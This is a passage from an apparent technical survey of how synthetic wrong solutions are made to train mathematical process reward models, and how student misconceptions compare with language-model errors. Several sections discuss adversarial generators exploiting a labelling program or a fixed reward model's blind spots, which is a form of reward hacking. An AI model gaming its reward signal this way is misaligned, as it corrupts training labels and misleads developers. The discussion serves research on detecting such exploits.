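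They trained six process reward models (PRMs), one for each type of error, and combined their scores to choose among 64 solutions to each test problem. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, this picked a correct solution for 93% of GSM8K problems and 58% of MATH problems, compared with 88% and 48% for a majority vote. However, a single PRM trained on the same inserted errors, labelled only as right or wrong, reached 90% and 54%, hardly better than the 90% and 53% of a PRM trained on the much smaller set of human-labelled solutions. A single model trained to name the type of error did no better. Most of the gain over an ordinary PRM therefore seems to come from using six specialised models rather than from the inserted errors.

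PRMBench, the benchmark of subtle errors mentioned earlier, was also made by editing. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o introduce errors into them, using a separate prompt for each of eight error types. A ninth category contains only correct solutions, to test whether a PRM marks correct steps as wrong. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 labelled steps.

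Redundancy and circular reasoning, two of the eight types, make up about a quarter of the cases. Song and colleagues note that redundant steps do not make a solution incorrect, so a developer interested in first errors would want to leave them out. The developer would also want to leave out cases where the answer is 0.25 but the question asked for a fraction.

The type closest to a misconception is "domain inconsistency", in which a step relies on a statement that holds in other cases but not in this one. The overgeneralized rules that Matz found in pupils' algebra would fit this type. But it doesn't specify which rule to overgeneralize, and the other types are just as broad. A "calculation error" could be 7 × 8 = 54 or 3.5 × 10 = 3.50, and only the second suggests a false rule, that multiplying by ten adds a zero. GPT-4o or Llama determines which error appears, so a developer who asks for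 1,000 calculation errors doesn't know how many distinct mistakes those will include.

### Recomputing the rest of the solution

Changing one step also affects the steps after it. Take the equation 3(x + 2) = 21, with this solution:

1. 3x + 6 = 21
2. 3x = 15
3. x = 5

If an editor changes line 2 to 3x = 27 and leaves line 3 alone, the two lines contradict each other. A PRM could learn to look for contradictions between neighbouring lines without checking whether line 2 follows from line 1. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026) make edits like this in *StructReward*, using a strong language model to rewrite exactly one step of a correct solution and leave the rest unchanged. They use the edited solutions to train a visual reasoning model to detect and locate errors.

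Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, recompute the later steps instead, which here would change line 3 to x = 9. Their method, published in May, works on logic puzzles:

1. Build a correct chain of reasoning backwards from a target conclusion, using a symbolic prover to confirm each step.
2. Pick a step in the middle and corrupt it in a way that suits the rule it uses.
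3. Run the prover from the corrupted conclusion to work out the later steps.
4. Check that the corrupted conclusion does not follow from the original facts and the steps before it, and discard the example if it does.
5. Translate the correct and corrupted chains into ordinary language, with the same names and background story.

In one example, the rule is that a character called London either grew up near the coast or learned to navigate by sound, but not both. The solution has already shown that London didn't grow up near the coast, so London must have learned to navigate by sound. The corrupted step treats the rule as if the two statements had to be both true or both false, and concludes that London didn't learn to navigate by sound.

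The check in step 4 matches the definition of a first error exactly, but it does not apply to every example. In about a fifth of the 20,000 training examples, the corruption affects the structure of the argument, and Chi and Wang test for that separately. Some of these "errors" are true statements that do follow, such as redundant steps. In another case, the chain skips a step and then uses a rule that needs the missing fact. In the published example of this, the missing fact follows from what is already known, and the chain still reaches the right conclusion. A strict marker might deduct a point for the gap, but many would accept it. These two types make up about 10% of the examples.

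Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 score on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 after 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000, although none of the examples involved mathematics. This is encouraging but weak evidence. A model that approves nearly every solution has an F1 score close to zero, so part of the rise may come from learning to flag errors at all. The final score is also well below the 40.1 that a Qwen PRM reached with noisy Monte Carlo labels, though that PRM had a different base model and far more training data, all of it mathematical.

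On logic problems, the trained PRMs were better than the untrained models at choosing among eight solutions. Average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen. It is unclear whether the Llama PRM also beat a majority vote. Chi and Wang report an average of 57.4% for the vote, but the seven task scores they list average 60.9%, so at least one figure must be wrong.

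They also tested five language models on 100 of their corrupted solutions. The best, Gemini 3.1, had a first-error accuracy of 0.825, compared with 0.575 for GPT-5 and 0.160 for GPT-4o. Gemini classified 94.1% of individual steps correctly, so finding the first error in a coherent argument was harder than judging individual steps. Some of its misses may be due to the doubtful structural labels.

This method is probably the closest published test of what malrule programs could do for a PRM. "Treat exactly one as both or neither" is a small false rule that a computer carries out, and as with a malrule, the rest of the solution follows from the result. The main difference is that the prover returns to the correct rules after one corrupted step, while a pupil who believed the false rule would apply it every time it came up. The errors also have limited variety, since three confusions about "and",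 "or" and "exactly one" account for 54% of the training examples. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the errors models make in open-ended reasoning.

### Damaging olympiad proofs

A prover can recompute a logic puzzle, but no existing program can do the same for an arbitrary olympiad proof written in ordinary language. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, instead used a marking scheme to control the errors in Trojan-Bench, which they released in October. They started with the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each damaged proof, they drew a target mark from 0 to 7 at random, matched parts of the reference proof to the marking scheme, and introduced errors, such as imprecise notation or lemmas applied without justification, that would lose the right number of points. Damage to a fundamental step loses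 more points because the parts that depend on it lose points too.

They made 48 proofs this way. Two annotators gave the same mark to 58% of them and were within one point on 85%. Experts do not fully agree on how much an error matters, even when someone planted it.

To produce more damaged proofs, Ospanov and colleagues gave a language model the reference proof, the marking scheme, a target score for each criterion and one human-made example. The model wrote a damaged proof, then criticized and revised it until it had approved several drafts in a row. Experts marked 50 of the results, and their marks matched the intended ones exactly in 67% of cases and within one point in 83%. The 17% that differed by more than one point suggest that a model's approval of its own damaged proofs is only a moderately reliable check. Because the labels are marks for whole proofs, they suit an outcome reward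 model better than a PRM, although the model's written justification for each mark could help someone find the damaged steps.

### A generator that plays against the reward model

A fixed set of edited solutions gets easier as the reward model learns from it. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) avoid this in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* by training the editor and the reward model against each other. Their method, APRM, uses two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. One, the generator, rewrites correct steps from MATH solutions. The other, the process reward model (PRM), receives the question, the earlier steps and the rewritten step, and predicts whether the rewritten step is correct.

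| Rewritten step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the generator writes a wrong step with probability q, and the PRM accepts a fraction a of the wrong steps. The generator's average reward is

qa − (1 − q).

When 90% of the generator's steps are wrong (q = 0.9) and the PRM accepts 30% of those wrong steps (a = 0.3), the generator's reward is 0.17. If it makes its errors subtler, so that the PRM accepts 60% of them but only 70% of its steps are wrong, its reward falls to 0.12. Subtler errors therefore raise the generator's reward only if it rarely writes a correct step by accident.

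Juneja and colleagues label each rewritten step by comparing it with the original, without using a language model as a judge. The rewrite must be between half and twice as long as the original and fairly close to it in wording and meaning, but not identical. A program then checks whether the two differ symbolically or numerically, and looks for illegal operations such as division by zero, violated theorem conditions and mismatched units. The symbolic check gives no result if it can't extract an expression from the step.

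Games like this can go in circles, with each player undoing the other's last improvement. To steady the training, Juneja and colleagues penalize both players for drifting from their starting models and reward them for keeping their output varied (an entropy bonus). They also replace the usual gradient step with optimistic gradient descent-ascent:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η[2F(zₜ) − F(zₜ₋₁)]

Here z stands for the parameters of both players, F for the gradients and η for the learning rate. Using the previous gradient as well as the current one damps the oscillations. They prove that this update converges to an equilibrium in a suitably well-behaved game, but do not claim that their neural networks reach one. Half of the PRM's training examples are original correct steps. The other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect old errors.

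The errors got subtler during training in a published example about a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The question asks for the probability of a 2 on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it doubled every face after an odd roll. By step 3,000, it worked out both new dice correctly but took a simple average of their probabilities of rolling a 2 (2/6 and 1/6) to get 1/4. Even first rolls are twice as likely as odd ones, so the correct weighted average is 2/9. The final version's arithmetic is sound, and its mistake could easily pass for a pupil's misconception about averages.

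In the main tests, the PRM guided four solvers, models that write solutions step by step, by choosing among up to five candidates for each step. Juneja and colleagues report average gains of 3.4 percentage points over the best rival PRM, which learned from a tree search, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. However, the gains in their results table average only 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench. The gain on OlympiadBench was 5.2 points, so they may have confused the two benchmarks in the text. On held-out problems from MATH, the dataset both players trained on, the adversarial PRM did about 0.9 points worse than its rival. The benefit was confined to less familiar problems, where a reward model is more likely to encounter new kinds of error.

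The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, show how much the results depend on stable training. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks with GPT-OSS-20B as the solver.

| Version of APRM | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 85.2 |
| Without the entropy bonus | 80.9 |
| Without the optimistic update | 79.2 |
| Without either | 78.4 |

The rival PRM averages 81.3 on the same three benchmarks, so the adversarially trained PRM falls behind it when either stabilizer is removed. These ablations provide little evidence about the effect of the adversarial errors. Freezing the generator while continuing to train the PRM would test whether the increasing difficulty of the errors matters, or whether any large supply of edited steps would work as well.

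The PRM also repeatedly missed some errors. It accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose signs do not alternate from term to term, and another that used Jensen's inequality where the function is not concave throughout. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator could not produce errors involving the conditions of theorems, so the PRM never learned to detect them. In a small test with larger models, enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the PRM, which fits this explanation.

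### Rewarding wrong answers that look right

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, train a generator to write entire wrong solutions. They first train a 4-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and then keep it fixed. The generator, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learns by reinforcement learning with the usual reward for a correct answer reversed:

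- A well-formatted solution with a wrong answer earns 1 + λᵣs + λ꜀q.
- A well-formatted solution with the correct answer earns λ꜀q.
- A badly formatted solution earns −1.

Here s is the reward model's score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, q is a language model's rating of the reasoning, and λᵣ and λ꜀ are their weights. The penalty for bad formatting prevents a generator from counting as wrong just by leaving out its final answer.

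In one published example, a wrong solution from this generator scored +3.34, above the +3.21 of a correct solution, while an ordinary wrong solution scored −3.13. Under the pairwise loss, the generator's solution would carry about 300 times as much weight as the ordinary one when each is paired with the correct solution. More generally, the generator's wrong solutions had mostly positive scores, close to those of correct solutions, while ordinary wrong solutions scored mostly below zero.

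The kind of mistake changed too. Di and colleagues had a language model classify the errors. In ordinary wrong solutions, most were faults of logic, such as a bad inference or a false premise. The generator's errors were mostly false facts, theorems and definitions within an otherwise coherent argument. This makes them more like malrules, many of which are false general statements like the cosine rule in the first section. But the generator's false theorems need not be ones that anybody believes, because it is rewarded for any false statement the reward model fails to detect. It may also never use the same one twice.

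Di and colleagues used these solutions to train solvers, not reward models. They paired each one with a correct solution and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the better of two answers. This raised the average accuracy of three solvers that had already gone through reinforcement learning by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Using ordinary wrong solutions instead lowered the average for all three, by as much as 3.9 points. The choice of negatives clearly affected the solvers, but the gains were small. A reward model might respond differently because it has to recognise the false theorem, whereas a solver only has to avoid writing it.

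### Traces of editing

A reward model trained on any edited data may learn to recognise the editing instead of the error. Agrawal and colleagues reject synthetic edits partly for this reason. If people wrote the correct steps and GPT-4o wrote the wrong ones, for example, a PRM could do well in training by detecting GPT-4o's style. It would then be of little use on solutions written entirely by one model.

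To avoid this, they create hard negatives by taking a later step from a solution and treating it as a wrong continuation of an earlier point in the same solution. For example, the final root of a quadratic equation would become a negative if it appeared before the simplifications that lead to it. This expanded their training set from about 26,000 pairs to about 220,000 without any new writing. But the root in this example is correct and follows from the problem. The PRM learns to penalize skipping ahead, which may be useful but is different from learning to spot a mistake.

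Adversarial training partly protects against such traces. In APRM, all the correct examples come from MATH's own solutions and all the wrong ones from the generator, which would ordinarily let the reward model learn to tell them apart by style. But the generator gets no reward for errors that its style gives away, so training pushes it to write more like the originals. Fixed edits don't adapt in this way. A developer who uses them could have the editing model paraphrase the correct steps too, then test whether a classifier can pick out the edited steps without seeing the problem. If the classifier does much better than chance, the edits have left traces.

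Song and colleagues found almost no correlation between PRMs' scores on the edited errors in PRMBench and how well they chose among eight solutions. Math-Shepherd's PRM did worst on PRMBench, with 47.0, but was the second best of seven at choosing solutions. This mismatch probably can't settle whether edited errors are unrealistic, because PRMs trained on different data scored almost the same as each other when choosing among eight solutions in the Qwen team's tests.

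### Edits that are still correct

A language model asked to put an error in a step sometimes fails. Five volunteers checked 10% of PRMBench and judged over 92% of the edits correct and reasonable. Up to 8% were therefore faulty, and some of those edited steps may still have been true. By comparison, Do and colleagues removed at most 2.4% of MalruleLib's problems, for reasons that included the malrule happening to give the right answer. Even a few bad labels matter, because they make up a growing share of a PRM's apparent misses as it gets better at catching real errors.

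Some editing methods hardly check whether the new step is wrong. The automatic checks in *StructReward* confirm that exactly one step changed and that a program can still read the solution, but if a language model replaced 3x = 15 with the equally true 6x = 30, the edit would pass. For most of their error types, Chi and Wang use a prover to confirm that the new conclusion does not follow, which requires problems that a prover can handle.

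In adversarial training, the generator can learn to exploit the labelling program. APRM's program compares each rewritten step with one reference step. If the reference were 3x = 15 and the generator wrote the equivalent 6x = 30, a program that subtracted one equation from the other would find a difference and could label the rewritten step wrong. The PRM would probably accept the step because it is correct, and the generator would receive the full +1. Such steps are easier to get past a good PRM than real errors, so training may push the generator towards mislabelled steps and teach the PRM to reject correct ones. Juneja and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, since their PRM agreed with human labels on a subset of PRM800K better than rival PRMs did. Checking a sample of the steps that earned the generator this reward by hand, starting with those from late in training, would be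 a more direct test.

Checking only the final answer is simpler and more reliable. If the reference answer is right, any solution with a wrong answer from the generator that Di and colleagues trained must contain an error. But this check doesn't show where the error is, so a developer who wanted to train a PRM on these solutions would still need someone to find it.

### Errors tailored to one reward model

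A generator trained against one reward model may produce errors that only that model fails to detect. The +3.34 in the example above came from the same reward model used to train the generator, so a high score is unsurprising. That reward model also makes many mistakes that a generator could exploit. When Di and colleagues gave it pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to MATH problems, it ranked the correct one higher in 81% of cases, compared with 73% for GPT-4.1.

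Their ablations suggest that the generator did exploit them. In the full method, they limit the reward model's score to the range from −3.5 to 3.5 and round it to one of eleven values, so that the generator can't gain from tiny differences. With negatives made this way, a solver that had not gone through reinforcement learning averaged 34.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. When the generator received the exact scores, the average fell to 32.3%, about the same as without the reward model and slightly below the untrained solver's 33.3%. The exact scores apparently gave the generator no useful guidance about what makes an error convincing.

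Errors that fool only one model are less of a problem when that model is the one being trained. They are hard negatives for it by definition, and the training is meant to remove its blind spots. In reinforcement learning, a solver also learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates, so a generator trained to fool the reward model may expose those errors in advance. One result from APRM fits this idea. When the adversarially trained PRM chose steps for the solver Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on MATH problems was 1.4 points lower than with a competing PRM. When the same two PRMs supplied rewards for training that solver, accuracy was 86.8% with the adversarial PRM and 83.0% with the other. This is a single comparison with one solver, but it suggests that adversarial errors are most valuable when a solver will be optimized against the reward model.

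The objection is stronger for a dataset that other developers will reuse. Errors designed to fool one reward model in 2026 may be easy for the next one to detect, so the generator would then need retraining. Juneja and colleagues also tested an earlier adversarial method by Bukharin and colleagues that relies on disagreement between two reward models, which should make it harder to exploit the quirks of either. The PRM they trained this way did considerably worse than APRM, but they had adapted the method from outcome reward models and could not use its original training data.

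### How much the developer controls

The methods differ in what a developer can decide in advance and how they know that the result is wrong.

| Method | What the developer chooses | How they know it is wrong | Steps after the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malrule program | The exact false rule | A correct program solves the same problem | Follow from the error |
| Editing by a language model | A broad type of error, and sometimes the step | Usually a human check of a sample, if any | May contradict the error |
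| Symbolic corruption | The type of error and the step | A prover checks most types | Follow from the error |
| Generator that rewrites steps | Only the rewards | A program compares the step with a reference | Not needed |
| Generator that writes whole solutions | Only the rewards | The final answer is wrong | Vary with the solution |

Control over the exact rule matters most when a developer has found a specific weakness. After seeing APRM's PRM accept the alternating series test for a series it doesn't apply to, the developer could write a malrule that uses the test whenever a series has both positive and negative terms. The program would produce as many examples as needed, along with valid uses of the test for contrast. The developer could also ask a language model for this error, but would have to check each result. An adversarial generator might never produce it.

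Malrules cannot adapt to the reward model as a generator does. A developer could combine malrules with adversarial training by training a small model to choose the malrule, the numbers and the place in the solution, and rewarding it whenever the PRM accepts the resulting step as correct. The malrule program would still write the steps, so the model could not earn rewards with vague or badly formatted solutions. It could still earn them by choosing numbers for which the false rule gives a correct result, as |a + b| = |a| + |b| does when a and b have the same sign, so the program would have to reject those cases before giving any reward.

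## Coverage: how far student errors and model errors overlap

How much a catalogue of student errors can help a reward model depends on how closely those errors resemble the ones language models make.

### Topics, kinds and frequencies

Coverage can refer to mathematical topics, to kinds of error, or to how often each kind occurs. MalruleLib's topics end at early high-school algebra, but its errors can appear in more advanced work. For example, a model evaluating an integral could write √(x² + 9) as x + 3, an error the library includes.

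A catalogue can also contain most kinds of error and still miss the common ones. Let pₖ be the share of students' errors that are of kind k, and qₖ the share of models' errors. One measure of overlap is

O = Σ min(pₖ, qₖ),

which is 1 if the two groups make the same errors equally often and 0 if they have no kind in common. Suppose 70% of students' errors are false rules, 25% are slips and 5% are unproved claims, while for models the shares are 10%, 20% and 70%. Both groups make all three kinds of error, but the overlap is only 35%.

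If students and models make the same errors at different rates, a developer can correct for this by sampling some malrules more often, but resampling can't add kinds of error that the catalogue lacks.

### Wrong answers that students and models share

In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) compared students and models on 3,202 multiple-choice questions, 807 of them in mathematics. Each question had four options and answers from at least 50 students. The models were from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

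They measured the models' preferences in two ways. In one, they gave the model the question with all four options and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. In the other, they gave it only the question and computed the probability it assigned to the text of each option, averaged over the words so that long answers had no disadvantage.

| Measure | Lettered options | Answer text alone | Chance |
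| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between the model's probabilities and students' choices of distractor | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.18 | 0 |
| How often an erring model picked the students' most common wrong answer | 49% to 59% | 39% to 44% | 33% |

The overlap is above chance in both cases but modest. The lower figures are probably more relevant to reward models, because a model solving an open-ended problem doesn't see distractors written to tempt students. However, the models couldn't write out any working under either method.

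Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk also report an alignment score, which divides the share of students who chose the model's wrong answer by the share who chose the most popular wrong answer. With lettered options, the models scored between 0.73 and 0.80. A model picking wrong answers at random could score nearly as high. It would average 0.72 in their own illustration, where the three distractors attract 30%, 20% and 15% of students.

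Agreement was somewhat higher for larger models. The smallest Qwen model picked students' most common wrong answer in 52% of its 1,781 errors, and the largest did so in 59% of its 435. The larger model may reason more like students, but its errors may also be concentrated in questions with one especially tempting distractor. Some of the 435 could also be mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong and both the model and most students choose the correct option, they will appear to share an error.

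Even when a student and a model really do give the same wrong answer, their reasoning may differ. A student who lines up the decimal points as in addition may answer 0.6 to 0.3 × 0.2. A model might correctly multiply 3 by 2, count one decimal place instead of two, and also answer 0.6. The student's false rule will produce wrong answers to many other multiplication problems, while the model may have made a slip. As in Ikram and colleagues' solutions, one wrong answer can come from different mistakes, and a process reward model (PRM) has to find the faulty step in each case.

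The study gives no separate results for mathematics, and its models date from 2024. Current models usually reason at length before answering and would probably get most of these questions right. Whether their remaining errors still resemble students' is unknown.

### Diversity and fidelity in simulated errors

In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write programs, each with one plausible student error. They compared these programs with about 74,000 faulty ones that undergraduates had written for the same 37 exercises.

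They measured edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one program's structure into another's. The average distance between a model's own programs measures how diverse its errors are. The distance from each program to the most similar student program measures its fidelity, and smaller distances mean closer matches. The table gives some of the results. "Reasoning first" means that the model described the error before writing the program, and "with revision" means that it criticized and rewrote its drafts.

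| Model and prompt | Distance between the model's programs | Distance to the nearest student program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning first | 72.6 | 87.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct prompt | 63.3 | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with revision | 46.9 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5, direct prompt | 52.5 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4o, direct prompt | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Keramati and colleagues describe a trade-off between diversity and fidelity, which appears in the two rows for Claude, where revision brought the errors closer to students' but made them less diverse. The trade-off is weaker across models, since Claude with the direct prompt beat GPT-5 and GPT-4o on both measures. Edit distance also tends to grow with program length, so writing elaborate code may make a model's errors look more diverse and less faithful than they are.

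On exercises that took students more attempts, the models generally made more varied errors, but these were less like the students' own. If the same is true in mathematics, the misconceptions a language model writes will resemble real students' misconceptions less as the problems get harder.

Two experts also sorted 205 student programs and 196 programs by Claude into eight kinds of error. Claude's programs included seven of the eight kinds, but by the measure above, the overlap in frequency was only about 65%. Faulty conditions made up 46% of Claude's errors and 25% of the students'. A leftover category, which included wrong overall approaches and programs with several faults, made up 7% of Claude's errors and 28% of the students'. Claude was told to include exactly one error, which explains part of this gap.

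The experts took 84% of Claude's programs for student work and rated them more plausible than real student programs, with an average of 4.27 out of 5 against 3.78. Keramati and colleagues think this is because each of Claude's programs contained one clean, recognisable misconception. They do not report how often the experts correctly identified real student work, so the experts may have answered "student" most of the time. Even if each error looks realistic, the set can still have the wrong mix of errors.

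Comparison with models' unprompted errors is more useful for a reward model. A developer could run the same nearest-match test with those errors in place of the student programs.

### Errors in models' solutions to word problems

The largest collection of such errors is MWPES-300K, which Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*. It has 304,865 wrong solutions from 15 models to problems ranging from elementary school to college level. GPT-4o described the errors in each solution, and a clustering algorithm grouped the descriptions into 39 kinds. The table shows the percentage of each model's errors that belong to six of these kinds.

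| Kind of error | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misunderstanding what the problem requires | 11.9 | 10.3 | 4.8 |
| Miscalculating during algebraic manipulation | 8.9 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Treating different algebraic expressions as equal | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Neglecting boundary conditions | 1.2 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| Assuming that overlapping events are independent | 2.2 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
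| Overlooking possible solutions | 2.8 | 2.3 | 5.7 |

The total number of errors fell by more than 60% from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini, but the number of independence errors barely changed, going from 2,020 to 2,076. As models improved, misreadings and algebra errors became rarer, and incomplete analysis caused a larger share of the remaining errors.

The kind of error closest to √(a² + b²) = a + b is treating different expressions as equal, which was rare in GPT-3.5 Turbo and absent from the two stronger models. This suggests that algebra malrules are a poor match for model errors, although the clusters are coarse and "miscalculating during algebraic manipulation" could include the same false rules. The dataset also leaves out flawed solutions with a correct final answer, so it would miss a model that compared decimals as whole numbers when doing so gave the right answer.

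The labels depend heavily on the categories available. GPT-4o chose the right error type only 36% of the time when Sun and colleagues gave it nine types from earlier research, but 83% of the time when they gave it nine types from their own clusters. Comparisons between taxonomies, or between a taxonomy and a catalogue of misconceptions, are therefore rough.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) later had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify 3,660 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-8B whose answers did not match the key. Gemini attributed 2,599 of the mismatches (71%) to a wrong key or a failure to read the answer properly, so faulty keys could also matter in the multiple-choice study. Of the remaining 1,061 solutions, it classified 41% as misunderstandings and 18% as faults of logic. Another 28% were mostly failed self-corrections, faulty summaries and hallucinations. Calculation errors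 and false beliefs about facts, theorems or definitions together made up 5%.

A model's misunderstandings can still look much like pupils' errors. In one problem, a graph's vertical axis is labelled every two squares in steps of 40 miles, from 0 to 160. Qwen3-8B treated each square as 40 miles instead of 20, so it calculated that a car had gone 320 miles in five hours, at 64 miles per hour instead of 32. A pupil could easily misread the scale in the same way. But Qwen3-8B then checked its total several times with the same wrong scale and declared it correct each time. A malrule program could reproduce the misreading, but a PRM trained on its output would get no examples of these false confirmations.

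### Errors in proofs

The gap between school catalogues and models' work is widest in proofs. *LeanPRM* notes that AI systems now prove long-standing open problems. Developers need reward models that can check such proofs. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote proofs for that dataset, mostly in algebra and number theory, and a language model classified the first error in each flawed proof. The most common class was unjustified assumptions (21% of the flawed proofs before filtering), and the next most common mathematical class was invalid bounds in inequalities (11%). Faulty algebraic identities, the class closest to algebra malrules, were less common than both. These figures are approximate, because Claude Opus 5 later judged that 13 of 30 assumptions classified as unjustified were sound.

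*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers harder problems, with 245 proofs drawn from university courses, doctoral examinations and similar sources. GPT-5.5 failed on 94 of them. In 44% of these failures it misread the problem or set out to prove the wrong thing, and no malrule corresponds to a bad plan for a proof. Another 28% involved errors of reasoning, such as false claims and miscalculations. Errors of reasoning were the largest group, at 46%, for a weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B.

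Kong and colleagues had experts mark every error in a second set of proofs, not just the first, because models often make a harmless slip before the mistake that ruins the argument. Counts of first errors may therefore overstate how often slips are the problem and understate deeper failures. In proofs written in a simplified formal language, however, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds that even the first errors of stronger models tend to be errors of logic, although it has too few failures for detailed statistics.

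At research level, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, drew on mathematicians' reports about models' attempts at ten unpublished questions from their own work. They distinguish four failures:

- The model invents a paper, a lemma or an attribution.
- It asserts a crucial claim without proof, as if it were common knowledge.
- It quietly solves an easier problem than the one it was given.
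- It carries out each local step correctly but never checks that the steps fit together.

For example, a model showed that a surface could be smoothed near each of its corners, but not that the separate smoothings were compatible. In another case, it based its argument on a false equivalence, which it called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The rest of the argument followed correctly from that claim, much as a malrule solution follows from its false rule. When Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash themselves, they found an unsupported crucial claim in each. The sample is very small, and the model is no longer among the strongest.

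Models also invent results in formal proofs. *MA-ProofBench* (2026) tested models on mathematical analysis in the proof language Lean, and the two main sources of error were unfinished proofs and references to library theorems or definitions that do not exist or do not fit. Lean rejects such references, but a reward model would have to recognise them in ordinary prose. The false theorems from Di and colleagues' adversarial generator are probably closer to these errors than any misconception in a school catalogue.

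### What research on undergraduates could add

Education researchers have also studied misconceptions about university mathematics. In 1981 David Tall and Shlomo Vinner described new university students who thought that a sequence gets close to its limit but never reaches it. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people, including many undergraduates, often judge two events together more likely than one of them alone. In their 1998 account of students' proofs, Guershon Harel and Larry Sowder described students who accept a general statement after checking a few examples.

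Models also make the last of these errors. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) includes drawing a universal conclusion from a few special cases in its taxonomy of models' faulty proofs. The error would also be easy to program. A malrule could calculate n² + n + 41 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, correctly identify 41, 43, 47 and 53 as primes, and output the conclusion that the formula always gives a prime. That conclusion is the first error, and it is false because n = 40 gives 41².

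Probability also looks promising. The false rule P(A and B) = P(A)P(B), applied to any two events whether or not they are independent, is as easy to run as a subtraction bug, and the independence errors in MWPES-300K suggest that stronger models still use it. Probability and analysis account for about two fifths of the undergraduate problems that Kong and colleagues collected. But models may not make every error that students make. For example, the taxonomies of model errors discussed here don't include the belief that a sequence never reaches its limit, so a developer would want evidence that models make this error before programming it.

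Many findings about undergraduates also describe beliefs rather than procedures. The belief that a sequence never reaches its limit, for example, does not determine what a student will write in the next line of a proof. Someone would have to work out the belief's consequences for each type of problem, and a language model might do this less reliably than it applies a simple algebra rule. University-level misconceptions could narrow the gap in topics, and to some extent in kinds of error, but they would not cover invented citations or a poor choice of strategy.

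### Kinds of error found in each group

The table compares the main kinds of error and gives a source for each. A dash means the sources discussed here do not document the error in that group, though the group may still make it.

| Kind of error | Documented in students by | Documented in models by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Mainly students** | | |
| Faulty written arithmetic, such as borrowing without reducing the next column | Brown and VanLehn | – |
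| Treating decimals as whole numbers | Olivier | – |
| **Mainly models** | | |
| Asserting the crucial step without proof | – | *LeanPRM*; Banerjee and Bhattacharjee |
| Inventing theorems, definitions or citations | – | Banerjee and Bhattacharjee; *MA-ProofBench* |
| Losing track of conditions across a long argument | – | Banerjee and Bhattacharjee |
| **Both** | | |
| Using a rule or theorem where it does not apply | Matz | *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* |
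| Generalizing from a few cases | Harel and Sowder | *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* |
| Misunderstanding the problem | Keramati and colleagues | Sun and colleagues; Tian and colleagues |
| Neglecting boundary cases | Keramati and colleagues (in programs) | Sun and colleagues |
| Slips in calculation | VanLehn | Sun and colleagues |

The division partly reflects what researchers looked for. Researchers who study schoolchildren rarely assign long proofs, so they have few chances to see a student lose track of a condition. Students, like models, may well skip the crucial step of a proof. Researchers who study models often label an error "calculation" without checking whether a false rule caused it.

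The kinds of error that students and models share are also broad. A pupil who splits √(a² + b²) into a + b and a model that applies a theorem from analysis without checking its conditions have both used a valid rule beyond where it applies. Training a PRM to reject the first error might not help it reject the second, because recognizing the second requires different mathematical knowledge.

A developer could measure the overlap more directly by using DEBUGGY's method. For each school-level problem that a current model gets wrong, a program would run every applicable malrule and record which ones give the model's exact answer. A person or a second model would then compare the steps, since a matching answer does not prove that the model made the same error. The share of errors that match in both answer and steps would estimate the catalogue's coverage, and the unmatched errors would show which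 rules to add.

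## Difficulty: whether misconception-based errors are hard to detect

A reward model that can solve a problem may be able to reject a wrong solution without finding the error. If it works out that 408 − 384 is 24, it can reject a solution whose final answer is 124 without checking how the pupil borrowed. This is the main doubt about using school misconceptions as hard negatives, because current models solve school problems very reliably.

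### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

Suppose a reward model finds the correct answer with probability s and then rejects any solution that disagrees with it. When it can't find the answer, it detects the error by reading the steps with probability d. It then rejects a solution with a wrong answer with probability

s + (1 − s)d.

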